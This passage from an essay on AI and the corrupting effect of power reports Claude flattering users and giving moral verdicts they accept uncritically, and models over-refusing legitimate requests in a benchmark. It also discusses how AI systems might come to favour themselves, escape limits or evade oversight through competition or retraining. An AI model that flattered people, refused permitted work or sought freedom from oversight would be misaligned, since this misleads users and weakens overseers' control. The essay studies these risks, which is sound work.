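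In the serious cases, people nearly always asked directly for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong. Claude often gave one, calling a partner "toxic" or "abusive", or telling the user to leave. Users seldom pushed back, and they appeared to accept the verdicts without thinking them through themselves. The most severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but people have so many conversations with chatbots that even a rare pattern affects many of them.

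When users rated conversations, they gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. A developer that trains its models on such ratings may therefore teach them to give verdicts.

Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of someone making a moral judgment against their own values because of Claude. Their method could detect this only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, so it would miss anyone who never noticed the change. The study is good evidence that some people ask Claude for moral verdicts and appear to accept them, but weak evidence about whether their values change. Most of the users were probably asking about partners and relatives rather than about their right to rule.

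### What current models refuse

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (October 2026) tested how 24 AI models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, respond to people who want more power. The researchers wrote 576 requests for help with shifting power and 192 that shifted no power but that a cautious model might still decline. Every request ended with a plea for help, and none mentioned a harmful or illegal method.

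| Type of request | What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | To make someone else lose power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | To gain power by taking it from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | Something sensitive that shifts no power | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than disempowerment, and disempowerment more often than self-empowerment. The average refusal rate for power grabs was six percentage points higher than the rates for disempowerment and self-empowerment added together, so combining the two seems to prompt additional refusals. The models refused 14 percent of attempts to take power from an individual and 41 percent of attempts to take it from a whole society. They refused slightly more often when the user was already dominant, though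 this difference appeared only when Martorell and colleagues pooled all the power-shifting requests.

PowerBench measures refusals, not corruption. Each test was a single message, so the models could not compare the user's present values with earlier ones, and a persistent user might have obtained more help. A higher refusal rate is also not necessarily better. Someone who wants a promotion that would displace their boss is asking for power at another person's expense, but the request is often legitimate. A model that refused every such request would be applying a flat prohibition like Yudkowsky's, except that his covers only cheating.

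The models also answered without the extra reasoning that many of them can do, and in a preliminary test of eight models, reasoning made refusals less frequent. A fuller test of how an AI system handles a principal's change of values would follow one user over many conversations as the user gained power and began to ask for different things.

### Whether power would corrupt an AI system

A developer might avoid the problem of corruptible principals by building a system that acts on its own good values, but only if power does not corrupt the system too. Yudkowsky, who attributed corruption by power to human evolution, wrote in 2008 that a well-designed AI system being corrupted by power would be like it starting to bleed red blood. He therefore did not apply his prohibition to AI systems that can estimate consequences accurately.

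A reader commenting on *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* suggested that corruption might come from competition in general rather than from anything peculiar to human evolution. If many AI systems compete for resources, those that favour themselves may grow and spread at the expense of the rest. Yudkowsky's claim might then hold only for a single system with no rivals. Another reader asked why a well-behaved system should lose, since it could do whatever the others did. The reply was that it would have to avoid some of the things that help the others win.

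This kind of competition would not corrupt any system in the sense used here, because no system's values would need to change. Self-serving systems would replace the others, as unscrupulous candidates may replace scrupulous ones in politics. But developers also retrain their systems and keep what succeeds. If gaining resources or escaping limits helps a system succeed, retraining could change its values in the same direction that power is supposed to change a president's.

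An observer can apply the marker to an AI system by counting computing power, continued operation and freedom from oversight among its interests. Telling whether a change serves the system is then no harder than telling whether one serves a person. But nobody knows how strong a sign of corruption such a change would be, because that depends on whether AI systems tend to err in their own favour, and evidence about humans cannot settle that.

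Readers of *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* disagreed in 2026 about whether powerful people or moral AI systems are more likely to go wrong. One thought that people with obedient AI systems would drift further, because power corrupts people, while a moral AI system would try to protect them from that corruption. The reply was that a moral AI system also has to be good at philosophy, which nobody knows how to ensure, whereas some groups of people have made philosophical progress over time. An obedient system might preserve people's ability to make such progress. But its user could go astray by repeatedly asking it to help change both of them, until neither had the values that might have led either to object.

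In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues that people worry too much about the corrupting effect of power. He thinks competition for power makes people worse, while completely secure power "probably purifies" them. Past rulers feared being overthrown and killed, and their advisers flattered them. In his view, a ruler with an obedient superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, would have nothing to fear and could always ask it for the truth. He puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 percent and stresses his uncertainty.

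No ruler has ever had such security, so no historical case can refute Herd, but the available psychology gives him little support. According to the leading theory of power, people become less restrained when they face fewer threats, and Kipnis's supervisors came to look down on their workers even though no rival threatened them. Herd also expects that a superintelligence would flatter its ruler only on request, and that the ruler would remember having asked. But in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, flattering agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting people's picture of reality. Many of the users had sought reassurance, and it is much easier to do that without noticing than to order a machine to lie without noticing.
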